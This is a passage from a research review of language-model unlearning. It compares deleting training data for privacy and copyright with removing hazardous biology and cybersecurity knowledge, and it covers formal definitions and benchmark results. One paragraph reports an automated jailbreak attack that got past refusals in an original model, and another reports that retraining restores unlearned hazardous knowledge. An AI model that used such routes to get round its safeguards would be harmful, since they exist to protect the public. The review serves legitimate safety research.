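Others object that a model's knowledge matters little because an attacker's real difficulty is getting materials and equipment. Li and colleagues reply that automated and outsourced laboratories may ease this difficulty, that some knowledge helps people get around it, and that more knowledge adds to the risk even if other obstacles remain. These are reasonable grounds for measuring knowledge, but a developer can't infer from them how much a 40-point drop in a score reduces the risk.

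### Rebuilding a removed ability

Barez and colleagues argue that unlearning cannot fully control what a model can do, because removing knowledge does not always remove a capability. A single fact may be fairly localised in a model, but a capability comes from combining many pieces of knowledge, most of them harmless and often from different subjects. If a developer removes what a model knows about a particular kind of software exploit, the model may still know enough basic programming to work the exploit out again. A model that has lost one route for synthesising a chemical may find another from the ordinary chemistry it keeps, and the new route may be harder to detect.

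The WMDP team took nearly the opposite view, reasoning that a cyberweapon needs several components, including a payload and a way to infect the target, so removing knowledge of the components should reduce the danger. The disagreement is about whether a model can work out the missing component from what remains. This seems more likely in computing, where a program's behaviour follows from rules that any competent programming assistant must know, than for the properties of a particular biological virus, which scientists had to discover by experiment.

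In their review of open problems, Barez and colleagues present rebuilding mainly as something models may do, without an experiment showing that an unlearned model did it. They cite experiments in which further training restored lost abilities, but those may only show that the method had hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. Their argument should become stronger as models get better at reasoning. Li and colleagues used models with 7 and 34 billion parameters, which may have been too weak to rebuild much, so their results can't rule out rebuilding in stronger models.

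### The price of cutting dual-use knowledge

Knowledge of virology and computer security is dual-use, meaning it serves both legitimate work and serious harm. The losses in the table fall mainly on people who need this knowledge. Zephyr-7B lost only 1.5 points on MMLU overall, but its virology score fell to chance. Yi-34B's computer security score fell from 84% to 46%. The MMLU questions on these subjects are largely introductory, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method removed too much.

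They had collected ordinary biology and computing texts to include in the retained data, which might have protected such knowledge. But they found that the method worked better with unrelated Wikipedia text, because training on similar texts tended to make the model relearn what it had just unlearned. The closer a useful subject is to the target, the harder it seems to be to remove the target without losing the subject too.

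The losses can also reduce safety. Security teams look for weaknesses to repair them, so unlearning may hurt them as much as it hurts attackers. Barez and colleagues add that a model that no longer understands a type of vulnerability may fail to recognise or avoid it in new code.

A developer can keep two models. Under structured access, as Li and colleagues describe it, everyday users get the unlearned model, while approved virologists and security professionals get the original. The developer must then verify its customers' identities and intentions and guard the original against theft. This arrangement would suit a safety team, but a company ordered to erase someone's data couldn't easily justify keeping an unaltered copy for selected customers.

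### Is deletion law the easier case?

Barez and colleagues call privacy and legal compliance the most viable use of unlearning, because it involves "specific, identifiable data points" rather than broad capabilities. Some requests fit this description. If a customer asks a company to delete the conversations in her account, an engineer can look up the account.

Other requests have much less clear limits. Bogen and colleagues consider someone who asks a company to remove pictures of her from the training data of an image generator. The company has to use imperfect recognition software to search a vast collection that isn't organised by who appears in it. It must also decide whether to include family photographs and pictures that show her only in the background. Even if it finds everything, the model might still infer something about her health from what it learned about similar people and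 details a user types in. The target of a privacy request can therefore extend beyond any list of examples, much as a dangerous ability does.

A safety team might unlearn a subject once before releasing each model, whereas a privacy team may have to repeat the process every week. Barez and colleagues warn that the damage accumulates, because each round starts from a model that previous rounds have degraded. They also note that under the law data are either deleted or not, while existing checks can only give probabilities.

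Their ranking still seems right as a comparison. A person's data are a smaller target than virology, and fewer people will go to great lengths to recover them. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) reach a similar ordering in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of unlearning as a security measure. They think that suppressing outputs is enough against people who try to extract copyrighted text, but that memorised personal data require a method that weakens the model's internal representation of the data. For hazardous knowledge they require "true forgetting", which no method they reviewed reliably achieves. The Munich court's ruling on stored song lyrics suggests that they set the standard for copyright too low.

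### Behind an interface, or free to download

A model's danger also depends on how its developer releases it. If people can reach it only through an interface, they can send prompts and sometimes upload data to train it further for a particular purpose, which is called fine-tuning. The developer controls everything else, so it can filter questions and answers, and it can apply unlearning after a customer fine-tunes the model but before anyone uses the result.

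Unlearning is useful here because a model trained to refuse dangerous questions still has the answers, and a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the refusal, can bring them out. Li and colleagues tested this with an automated attack that searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply. The attack succeeded within 50 steps on the original Yi-34B, but on the unlearned version it had produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours of computing. The result is encouraging, but they tried only one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt, and it gives little evidence about other attacks.

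An attacker who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, can remove any filter, inspect the model's internal signals and retrain it. Li and colleagues tested retraining by unlearning cybersecurity in a 7-billion-parameter model and then training it further on cybersecurity text. Its WMDP score recovered, and they concluded that their method does not reduce the risk from open models.

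Barez and colleagues cite studies in which training on a small amount of harmless, unrelated data was enough to bring hazardous knowledge back. Retraining can therefore help attackers who have no hazardous texts, and they probably need the model more than attackers who do. Barez and colleagues also describe methods designed to resist such retraining, but so far these substantially reduce efficiency, stability or performance on ordinary tasks. Another approach is to filter the training data before the model learns anything.

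Developers of open-weight models have the least assurance that hazardous knowledge will stay removed. If one person restores it, they can share the altered copy with everyone else.

### What a safety team would want from a method

A safety team needs a method whose effect extends beyond the examples in its forget set. One way to check this, as with the 122 withheld questions, is to unlearn from a sample and then test the model on material the method never used. Matching a model retrained without the forget set, which is how Shankar and colleagues define true forgetting, isn't enough because the retrained model could still learn the same virology from other papers. Barez and colleagues expect developers to revise the target several times as they discover new ways for a harmful capability to appear.

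The removal also has to withstand attempts by likely attackers to recover the knowledge. Barez and colleagues want evaluators to test whether it can be recovered indirectly, including by combining the knowledge that remains, or by deliberately reversing the unlearning. A safety team has to plan for a patient, well-funded attacker, who will have complete access to the model if the team publishes its parameters.

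Finally, the method must leave enough useful knowledge behind. Zephyr-7B's average score fell only slightly even though its virology score collapsed, so the team needs to limit the loss allowed in each neighbouring subject. The right limits depend on who will use the model, since a hospital laboratory needs virology knowledge that a customer-service chatbot can do without.

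## Do the two aims call for the same change to the model?

Suppose a language model's training data include 1,000 documents about a dangerous technique. One woman wrote five of them and asks the company to delete her work. The company's safety team wants the model to lose all knowledge of the technique, and happens to have collected the same five documents as examples. An unlearning method would therefore receive the same model and the same forget set for both requests.

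Suppose the model now answers 80% of a set of test questions about the technique correctly. If the company retrained it without the woman's five documents, it would answer 79% correctly, because the other 995 teach nearly the same things. If it were retrained without any of the 1,000, it would answer 30% correctly, slightly better than guessing on questions with four options. Deleting the five documents should therefore lead to the 79% model, and removing the capability should lead to the 30% model.

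### One forget set, two definitions

Retraining a model twice on the same data gives two slightly different models, because chance affects the starting parameters and the order in which the computer processes the texts. A definition of deletion therefore has to compare the probabilities of ending up with different models. Triantafillou and colleagues use a definition that Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi published in 2021. D is the training data, S is the forget set and A is the training procedure, so A(D) is the original model and A(D \ S) is the retrained reference. U is the unlearning method, which starts from the original model, the forget set and the training data. It achieves (ε, δ) deletion if both of these hold for every set R of possible models:

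Pr[A(D \ S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ

Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D \ S) ∈ R] + δ

Suppose R is the set of models that can recite one of the woman's paragraphs, and retraining without her documents produces such a model 1% of the time. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, then under the lower inequality, the unlearning method can produce one at most about 1.1% of the time. A positive δ raises this limit slightly. If ε and δ are both zero, the probabilities match and the unlearning is exact.

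The upper inequality prevents a method from removing too much. Let R now be the set of models that can answer most of the test questions about the technique. Nearly every model retrained without the five documents would be in R, so the unlearned model must nearly always be in R too. A method that removes all knowledge of the technique therefore fails as a method of deletion.

For capability removal, Triantafillou and colleagues sketch a definition with a different reference. The method still receives only S, a few representative examples, but its result should be indistinguishable from A(D \ S_full), where S_full is the set of all training examples that capture the unwanted behaviour. They leave open how to measure indistinguishability here.

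A few examples don't determine what the complete set is. The woman's five documents could represent the dangerous technique, her prose style or chemistry writing in general, and the method has to target one of these. Some abilities may not have a sensible complete set. Triantafillou and colleagues give edge detection in an image model as an example, since it may come from many different pictures, and they leave such general capabilities outside their definition. They also note that researchers often work with large models whose training data they can't see, so the examples in the forget set may never have been in that data. Their definition would need broadening to cover such cases, which probably include much of the work on hazardous knowledge.

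### When deletion should change almost nothing

How much a deletion should change the model depends on how much the deleted examples influenced it. Triantafillou and colleagues measure this with a score that Feldman defined in 2020. An example's score is its influence on itself, which is the probability that a model trained on all the data predicts its label, minus the probability that a model trained without that example does. A photograph of a cat mislabelled as a chair scores high, because a model would rarely call that cat a chair unless it had seen the label in training. Cross-influence is the same difference measured on a second example, and it shows how much training on one document helps the model predict another.

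The woman's documents might fall into any of three cases:

- If they have little influence on themselves or on other examples, because they repeat what the rest say, deleting them should leave the model as it is.
- If they have a strong influence on themselves but little on anything else, the model should lose those documents and nothing more. A phone number that appears only in her documents would be like this.
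- If they have a strong influence on themselves and on others, the model should lose them and also get worse elsewhere. This could happen if she were the only author to explain a step that the other documents take for granted.

The safety team wants a large change in all three cases. Even if no single document matters much, the 1,000 together account for 50 of the model's 80 points. Each has little influence because the others teach much of the same material, so adding up their individual scores would badly underestimate what the whole set taught the model.

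The difference is clearest in a model trained with differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect the result. Such a model already satisfies the (ε, δ) definition for the deletion of any single example, so the company can honour the request without changing the parameters. The model may still contain detailed knowledge of the technique, because it learned it from many documents and didn't depend on any one of them, and the safety team would still have to remove that knowledge.

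The guarantee weakens as the number of deleted examples grows. In the simplest form of differential privacy, where δ is zero, the standard bound on ε grows in proportion to that number. If ε is 0.1 for one document, it is 0.5 for the woman's five, and the probabilities can differ by a factor of up to about 1.65. For all 1,000 documents, ε is 100 and the factor is more than 10^43, which is too large to be a useful limit.

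### No model can be close to both references

Yoon and colleagues define approximate unlearning more generally. The researcher chooses a distance measure, Dist, and a tolerance, τ. The method succeeds if its result is within τ of the retrained reference. The researcher can apply the same test to capability removal by using the other reference.

Call the model retrained without the forget set F, the model retrained without the complete set C, and the method's result M. (Strictly, each is a distribution of models.) Suppose M is within τ of both references. The triangle inequality holds that going from F to C by way of M can't be shorter than going directly, so

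Dist(F, C) ≤ Dist(F, M) + Dist(M, C) ≤ τ + τ = 2τ.

If F and C are more than 2τ apart, no such M exists. In the invented example, the references are 49 points apart in test accuracy. With a tolerance of five points, the deletion team would accept a score between 74% and 84%, and the safety team would accept a score between 25% and 35%. One model could satisfy both teams only if the tolerance were at least 24.5 points. At exactly 24.5 points, the model would have to score 54.5%, which neither team wants.

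The (ε, δ) definition isn't a distance in this sense, but chaining its inequalities has a similar effect. If δ is zero and M satisfies the definition against both references, then for every set R

Pr[F ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M ∈ R] ≤ e^(2ε) · Pr[C ∈ R].

Suppose 99% of the models retrained without the five documents score above 50%, but only 1% of those retrained without all 1,000 do. Then e^(2ε) must be at least 99, so ε must be at least about 2.3. An ε of 2.3 allows the method to make an outcome about ten times as likely as retraining would, which is a weak guarantee to offer a privacy regulator.

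The argument rules out a single model that satisfies both definitions. A company could still run the same algorithm twice with different settings and get two models. But if the algorithm receives only the model, the forget set and the training data, its output can't depend on which team sent them, so it can't give each team what it wants.

A model retrained without all 1,000 documents has never seen the woman's five, so in practice she would have little to complain about, even though this doesn't meet the technical definition of deleting her work. The people who lose are those who wanted the model to keep what it had learned from the other 995. Few of them would have a good objection if the documents describe a dangerous technique, but many would if they are about bread-making. This helps the company only if it has actually retrained the model, because a method that just scrambles the model's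 answers about the technique could leave the woman's name and phone number intact.

### How much of a subject has to go

Experiments with real data also show that a model can still recognise a subject after many examples of it have been deleted from the training data. In *Distributional Unlearning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025) trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments and tried to make it forget those containing any of five common swear words, which made up 8.6% of the training data. They deleted a growing share of these comments and retrained the classifier each time. It still caught about 88% of such comments until roughly 80% of the examples were gone, even when the most distinctive ones were deleted first. An image classifier's accuracy on cats halved only after they deleted 80% of the cat pictures at random, or 50% if they chose the pictures carefully.

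These were small classifiers, so the percentages may not carry over to language models. Still, the results suggest that after a request covering 0.5% of the documents on a subject, like the woman's, the retrained reference model would perform almost as well on that subject as the original.

Allouah and colleagues also define forgetting a subject without using a retrained model as the reference. They treat the data to forget and the data to keep as two distributions, p₁ and p₂, and look for an edited distribution p that is far from the former and close to the latter. In slightly changed notation, they require

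KL(p₁ ‖ p) ≥ a and KL(p₂ ‖ p) ≤ b,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how poorly one distribution stands in for another. A larger a means more forgetting, and a smaller b means less damage to the rest. For bell curves of equal width, they worked out the smallest possible damage. If K is the divergence of p₁ from p₂, forgetting up to a = K need cost nothing, since deleting all the unwanted data achieves it. Beyond that point, b is at least (√a − √K)². With K = 2, for example, raising a to 8 costs a b of 2.

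A safety team might want to go further. The model that scores 30% still does slightly better than guessing, perhaps because general chemistry helps with some questions. Pushing its score down to 25%, the level of guessing, would leave it knowing less than if it had never seen any of the 1,000 documents, and would probably damage its general knowledge of chemistry.

### Where the conflict disappears

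If the forget set contains every example that teaches the technique, S and S_full are the same, and so are the two references. This may happen when only one source teaches something, such as an obscure song that appears in a single file. The company could also make the references the same by putting all 1,000 documents in the forget set for both purposes, provided it can find them. *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions* (2026), a theoretical study of forgetting whole groups of data, acknowledges that finding all the relevant data may be difficult. Its method assumes that somebody has already labelled which samples belong to the unwanted group.

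The other solution is to specify how far the method should generalise. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) distinguishes under-forgetting, where asking in a different way recovers the information, from over-forgetting, where the model also loses related facts it should keep. It notes that the retained data in effect define what the method has to forget. In the invented example, the privacy team would include the other 995 documents in the retained data to help preserve what the model learned from them. The safety team would leave them out, perhaps replacing them with ordinary chemistry texts to show where forgetting should stop. The same algorithm could then have a different target model in each case.

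Ahmed, Ahsan and Zaheer (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization in Machine Unlearning via Label-Conditioned Energy Magnitude Regularization*, built a more direct control into an image classifier. They trained it on 26 kinds of object in photographs, sketches, clip art and paintings, then made it forget an object using only its sketches. Their method measures how closely each retained picture resembles the forget set and pushes the classifier to forget the most similar ones too. A mask can limit this to pictures of the same object in other styles or allow pictures of any object. The table compares the percentage of pictures that the classifier got wrong, with the mask set to allow any object, to the percentage that a classifier retrained without the sketches got wrong.

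| Sketches removed | Retrained, sketches | Retrained, other styles | Their method, sketches | Their method, other styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 19.9 | 3.3 | 96.1 | 83.7 |
| Lion | 46.7 | 4.1 | 99.4 | 98.5 |
| Scissors | 54.9 | 4.5 | 100.0 | 99.2 |

The retrained classifier still recognised most tigers because it had learned about them from the photographs, clip art and paintings. Ahmed and colleagues describe this as a case in which "the deletion never takes place". Under the (ε, δ) definition, however, retraining gives exactly the right result and their own method fails. For someone who wants the classifier not to recognise tigers at all, their method succeeds and retraining fails.

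Control over how far the forgetting spreads is fairly coarse. The classifier's accuracy on the retained classes fell from about 96% to between 77% and 81%. Its accuracy on lions, the most similar animal, fell by 75% when it forgot tigers, and its accuracy on pliers fell by 46% when it forgot scissors. Some of the spread happened even without the extra push, because different objects share the same parameters. With the push switched off, the classifier still misidentified 73.6% of the tiger sketches, compared with 19.9% for the retrained classifier. The method could therefore stop short of full capability removal, but it couldn't limit the change to plain deletion.

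In one test on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, the forget set was a whole class. After unlearning, the classifier got every picture of that class wrong and kept on average 98.5% of its accuracy on the other nine. A membership inference test did no better than chance. A classifier retrained without cat pictures would also be unable to name a cat, so here the privacy team and the safety team would want much the same change.

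Unlearning that spreads beyond its target can also be useful. Triantafillou and colleagues cite a study in which a language model that unlearned the steps for committing theft may also have unlearned how to make a bomb. A safety team might welcome this, but a company deleting one person's essay on burglary would have to treat it as unintended damage to the model.

### Who gets to keep the word?

Triantafillou and colleagues would keep "unlearning" for capability removal, and Yoon and colleagues would keep it for deletion, but both think that using one word for both aims leads researchers to misread results. Triantafillou and colleagues cite negative preference optimisation, a method that lowers the probability of particular answers. Other researchers found that it stopped a model from producing the target text, but the model still gave paraphrases containing the unwanted knowledge. This is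 a failure if the aim was to remove the knowledge. If the aim was to delete one document and other documents contain the same facts, a model retrained without that document would paraphrase them too.

Yoon and colleagues argue that a forget set gives deletion an objective target, whereas the aims of safety and product teams depend on policy choices like those behind the WMDP test. Removing even a single fact requires such choices. If a model has to forget that Paris is the capital of France, someone must decide whether it may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital.

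Their main example is a company that trains its model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning written out by another company's model. This improves the model's mathematics, and the company then has to unlearn the data. It could train the model to refuse the problems in that dataset, and the model would pass a test that used only those problems, but it would keep the general skill it gained from the data. Under the deletion standard, the company has to test the model on new problems and compare it with a model retrained without the unauthorised data. If the retrained model lacks the skill, the unlearned model must lose it too. Deletion can therefore require a company to remove a capability, even a harmless and valuable one. If the retrained model has the skill anyway, because it learned from textbooks, the unlearned model may keep it.

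Yoon and colleagues respond to the objection that a model need only withhold information, since exposure is often what does the harm. They agree that withholding is often enough when the aim is to control outputs, but not when someone has asked for the influence of the data to be removed, because a model can withhold an answer and still have the skill. They also accept critics' point that removing behaviour according to a policy is useful and often works without access to the training data, and object only to describing the result as deletion.

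A more practical objection is that nobody can afford to retrain the largest models just for a reference. Defenders of the retraining standard reply that a standard can be right even if it is hard to meet. Researchers can use a substitute, such as a smaller retrained model or a version saved before the company added the disputed data, and state what it approximates. If they have no reasonable substitute, they should claim only that they have controlled the model's outputs.

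Retraining may also produce a model that nobody wants, one that invents answers where it used to have facts or still gives the "forgotten" answer because the same information appears in other data. Yoon and colleagues reply that both results are to be expected, because removing a dataset's influence doesn't guarantee that the model will answer accurately or withhold the information. Their reply is consistent, but the retrained reference model may still not give the woman what she asked for.

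*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, a privacy paper, raises a more serious problem with using the retrained model as the reference. It describes an attack on systems that match perfect retraining after every deletion. For certain tasks that are secure when nobody deletes anything, an attacker who controls a few data points can reconstruct almost the whole dataset by asking the system to delete them. Matching the retrained model can therefore expose people who never asked for deletion. The paper proposes a definition that protects them and still allows some basic uses, including sums and statistical learning. It is unclear how much the attack matters for large language models, since they seldom match perfect retraining, but it weakens the case for treating the retrained model as the only legitimate standard for privacy.

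The last objection is that researchers could keep "unlearning" as a general term and add qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning". Yoon and colleagues call this a reasonable compromise if each qualifier comes with its own guarantee and reference. Triantafillou and colleagues are more sceptical of "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning", because it isn't clear whether these terms describe the method's input or its output. Removing a single document can leave a model unchanged or destroy a whole concept. Their point is fair, but naming the reference solves the problem whichever word people use. For example, "we tried to match a model retrained without these five documents" is clear without any special term.

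### Deletion law is also divided

The distinction between deletion and capability removal does not match the one between legal compliance and safety, because a rights-holder might want either change. Triantafillou and colleagues class removing copyrighted sentences from the Harry Potter books as deletion, and removing an artistic style as capability removal.

Bogen and colleagues trace such problems to five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what the methods do:

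1. Suppressing outputs doesn't remove the training data's influence.
2. Removing training data doesn't guarantee that the model will stop producing similar outputs.
3. A model is not the same as its outputs, which also depend on what a user types in.
4. Outputs are not the same as the uses people make of them.
5. Either approach can damage things nobody meant to touch.

CommonCanvas, the image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures, illustrates the second mismatch. It never saw the unlicensed images of Mickey Mouse, so it already is the retrained reference and has nothing to delete, yet it can still draw him. That drawing could infringe copyright, because US courts ask whether a work is "substantially similar" to the original.

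To prevent this, the developers would need to remove the character, along with the family photographs that show him and perhaps people in costume. Bogen and colleagues think a developer might even have to make the model unlearn other cartoon mice, which don't infringe anything. This would remove a capability for a legal purpose, and it raises the same problem as removing dangerous chemistry, because nobody can say exactly where the concept ends. It may also go further than the law requires, since copyright allows some uses of a character, such as parody.

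The retrained reference is also poor evidence in court. If a company accused of copying retrains its model without the plaintiff's work and still gets a similar picture, that doesn't prove independent creation, because the retraining data may include other copies of the work or pictures derived from it. If the retrained model produces something different, that doesn't prove much for the plaintiff either, because two models trained on the same data can also give different outputs.

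Privacy requests divide in a similar way. Retraining the model without a person's data may be enough if she objects only to a company using it without consent, but not if she fears exposure, because the retrained model might still infer her state of health from other people's data and the details a user types in. California's privacy regulators treat such inferences as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile. The company can delete an inference it has stored. If the model makes the inference only when somebody supplies her details, the company has no record or training example of hers left to delete, so it would have to stop the model from making that kind of inference about her.

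## What is the case for a shared toolkit, and how have shared methods performed?

The case for a shared toolkit is that legal compliance and hazard removal require much of the same work, even though the results needed are different. Whether a company has to erase one person's documents or remove knowledge of a dangerous technique, an engineer collects text for the model to forget, changes the parameters and checks that the model still does everything else.

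### One formula with an interchangeable part

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, set out the formulas of nine unlearning methods for language models. All but the simplest minimise the score described earlier, J = λ_f L_f + λ_r L_r, with a forgetting term, a retention term and no penalty on changes to the parameters. The forgetting term L_f largely determines what kind of model comes out, and the methods differ mainly in how they define it:

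- Gradient ascent makes the model worse at predicting the unwanted text, with no limit on how much worse. Adding a retention term to it gives a method called GradDiff.
- Negative preference optimisation (NPO) also makes the text less likely, but eases off as the model moves away from its original predictions. SimNPO is a later variant that drops the comparison with the original model.
- Substitution methods train the model to give another answer, either "I don't know" (IdkNLL and IdkDPO) or a plausible falsehood that the model itself made up (AltPO).
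- RMU, described earlier, disrupts the model's internal signals on the unwanted text, while its retention term holds the signals on other text in place.
- UNDIAL trains the model to match its own original predictions after lowering the score of each unwanted word.

NPO shows how much depends on the details of the forgetting term. Let r be the probability that the new model gives the text, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. Then

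L_f = −(2/β) log σ(−β log r),

where β is a constant and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Differentiating this shows that training pushes the text's log-probability down with a strength of 2r^β / (1 + r^β). At the start r is 1, so the strength is 1, the same as for gradient ascent. If β is 0.1, the strength falls to about 0.18 once the text has become ten billion times less likely. A passage of 100 words gets there when each word has become about a fifth less likely, so the brake starts to work fairly early.

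None of these forgetting terms includes the retrained model. A privacy team would ideally minimise the distance to that model, but anyone who can compute the distance already has the model and doesn't need unlearning. Engineers therefore have to control the result by tuning the weights and choosing when to stop. Dorna and colleagues consider it crucial for privacy to detect when the model's behaviour has returned to its default state and stop there.

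Defenders of a shared toolkit could therefore argue that a single run might produce the model the privacy team wants on its way to the one the safety team wants. In the earlier example of 1,000 documents, the engineer would stop at a test score of 79% for the privacy team and 30% for the safety team. But many different models score 79%, and the run might not produce the one the privacy team wants.

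### What the two teams could share

Software is the easiest thing to share. Before the OpenUnlearning toolkit, according to Dorna and colleagues, researchers usually tried a new method on a single benchmark because adapting the code to others took too much effort. NPO had different formulas on two benchmarks, and RMU existed only for WMDP. OpenUnlearning combined nine methods and 16 measures with the three most-used benchmarks, WMDP, TOFU and MUSE, so a researcher can write a method once and run it on all three. An experiment on a one-billion-parameter model takes about 15 minutes. *K-Bench* (2026) counts 13 methods in the toolkit.

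Privacy and safety teams could also share the work of checking their tests. Dorna and colleagues trained 60 small models, half with a set of target facts and half without, and tested how well 12 measures distinguished the two groups. They then checked whether the measures remained reliable after they compressed unlearned models or retrained them on the forgotten data. Extraction strength, which measures how little of a text a model needs to see before it can complete the rest, performed best overall. Membership inference tests separated the two groups well, but compressing a model often changed their results. Both teams could use these findings without repeating the experiment.

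The most serious argument for a shared toolkit is that a company usually deploys one set of parameters to everybody, so the changes for legal compliance and hazard removal have to end up in the same model. If two teams apply unrelated procedures one after the other, the second may undo some of the first's work. With a common objective, an engineer could balance both forgetting terms against a single retention term.

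Most people who ask for erasure have written nothing about weapons, so the conflict between the two retrained references doesn't rule this out either. The company can then aim for one consistent target, a model trained without their documents and without everything that teaches the dangerous technique. The forgetting term would be narrow for their documents and broad for the material that teaches the technique.

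*Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) trains a single corrector for a model's responses on a mixture of privacy and hazardous-knowledge examples. This comes close to a shared unlearning method, but correcting responses suppresses knowledge without removing it from the model, and a shared filter is much easier to build than a shared removal method.

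### TOFU's invented authors

The evidence for shared methods comes mostly from running them on the three benchmarks, which test rather different things. TOFU, released in 2024, consists of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictional authors, with 20 for each author. Researchers train a model on the full set, then use an unlearning method to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. They also train a second model without those authors as the retrained reference, which takes little compute because the dataset is small.

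The main measure, forget quality, compares the unlearned model with the reference. For each question about a forgotten author, it divides the probability that a model gives a correct answer by the probability that it gives a similar but wrong one. A statistical test then estimates how plausible it is that the two models' ratios come from the same distribution. A result near 1 means that the test found no detectable difference between the models, and a result near 0 means that they clearly differ. A separate utility score covers the remaining authors, real authors and general facts.

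This makes TOFU a test of example-level deletion, but Yoon and colleagues point out that several later studies leave out the retrained model and count a method as successful if the forgotten answers no longer appear. A method that only makes the model refuse to answer can do well on that version of the test.

TOFU also doesn't test the hardest case for a shared method, where legal compliance and hazard removal require different results. The authors in its dataset are fictional, so nearly everything the model knows about them comes from their 20 questions. The forget set is therefore close to complete, and a model trained without it is the right target for both aims. Doing well on TOFU shows that a method can reach this shared target, but not that it can distinguish the two targets when they differ.

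### MUSE's six criteria

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is a broader test of unlearning for privacy and copyright requests. It covers what the data's owner would want, which is a model that can't recite the text, can't answer questions about it and doesn't reveal that the text was in the training data. It also covers what the company deploying the model would want, which is for the model to keep its other abilities and cope with both large and repeated deletions.

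They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, Llama 2, on two sets of BBC articles published after its release, then used each method to make the model forget one set. They compared the results with the same base model fine-tuned only on the other set. A second test used the Harry Potter novels as the forget set and a fan encyclopedia about them as the retained data. The table shows results on the first four criteria for the news articles. The recitation, knowledge and utility scores measure how closely the model's text matches the real passage or answer. In the methods marked "KL", the retention term penalises predictions on the retained articles that differ from the original model's.

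| Method | Recites text | Knows content | Privacy leakage | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained reference | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| GradDiff | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 27.4 | 50.2 | −96.1 | 44.8 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.4 | 0.0 |
| NPO + retained training | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |
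| NPO + KL | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8 | 45.4 |
| Task vectors | 57.2 | 66.2 | −99.8 | 55.8 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 19.7 | 21.2 | 109.6 | 28.3 |

The last two methods don't use the common objective. Task vectors overtrain the model on the unwanted text, measure how its parameters change, and subtract that change from the original parameters. The version of "Who's Harry Potter" (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) used here adjusts the model's predictions while it generates text.

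Stopping recitation was fairly easy. On the news articles, five of the eight methods reduced recitation to the retrained model's level or below, and four scored no higher than that model on questions about the content. The retrained model still scores 33.1 on those questions, so a score of zero means a method removed more than deletion requires. Gradient ascent and NPO on their own scored zero on everything, including the articles they were supposed to keep, so they effectively destroyed the model. Task vectors preserved the model's abilities but removed hardly anything.

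The privacy column depends on a membership inference test. The test scores how unfamiliar each article looks to the model, and its AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen forgotten article looks less familiar than a randomly chosen one that was never in training. An AUC of 0.5 means that an attacker can only guess. The leakage score, which Lee and colleagues report as a percentage, is

(AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model.

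Leakage between −5% and 5% counts as success. On the news articles, gradient ascent + KL has a leakage of −96.1%, which works out to an AUC of about 0.02, compared with 0.47 for the retrained model. This is under-unlearning. Nearly every forgotten article still looks familiar to the model, so an attacker can tell that the model was trained on it. GradDiff has the opposite problem, with a leakage of 108.1% and an AUC of about 0.98. The forgotten articles now look much stranger to the model than articles it has never seen, so an attacker can identify them just as reliably.

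Only gradient ascent came near the acceptable range, at 5.2%, but the resulting model had a utility of zero. On the Harry Potter books, no method got closer than 24.3%, and the two closest also had zero utility. The leakage in both directions is a reason for caution about using a safety team's method for privacy requests, because a safety team has good reason to push forgetting further than retraining would.

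For the fifth criterion, Lee and colleagues increased the news forget set from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens (words or parts of words). With gradient ascent, NPO and their variants, utility fell as the forget set grew. For the sixth, they split the larger set into four equal requests and ran the methods on each in turn. Utility tended to drop significantly with each further request. They concluded that the methods of 2024 were not ready for real use.

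### What has replaced the methods of 2024

Later methods have improved on some of this. *GROM* (2026) reports a privacy leakage of −3.80 on the MUSE news articles, within the range that Lee and colleagues accept, while NPO and GradDiff have values above 100. Its combined score was 55.93, compared with 49.81 for SimNPO, the best of the other methods. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) added a term to several existing methods. SimNPO with this term did best on both the news articles and the books, though it removed slightly too much from the news model.

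So the trade-off between leaking too much and destroying the model was largely a weakness of the early methods, at least on this benchmark. There is less evidence on repeated requests. *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* (2025), for example, uses MUSE but measures only the first four criteria. A company that receives thousands of erasure requests needs a method that meets the last two just as much.

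### Do the rankings carry over?

It would help the case for a shared toolkit if the same method were best for both legal compliance and hazard removal. Dorna and colleagues compared eight methods and tried 27 settings for each, but only on TOFU with a one-billion-parameter model. They scored forgetting, privacy and utility from 0 to 1 and combined the scores in a harmonic mean, which stays low if any of the three is low. They also ranked the methods without the privacy score.

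| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall | Overall without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
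| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

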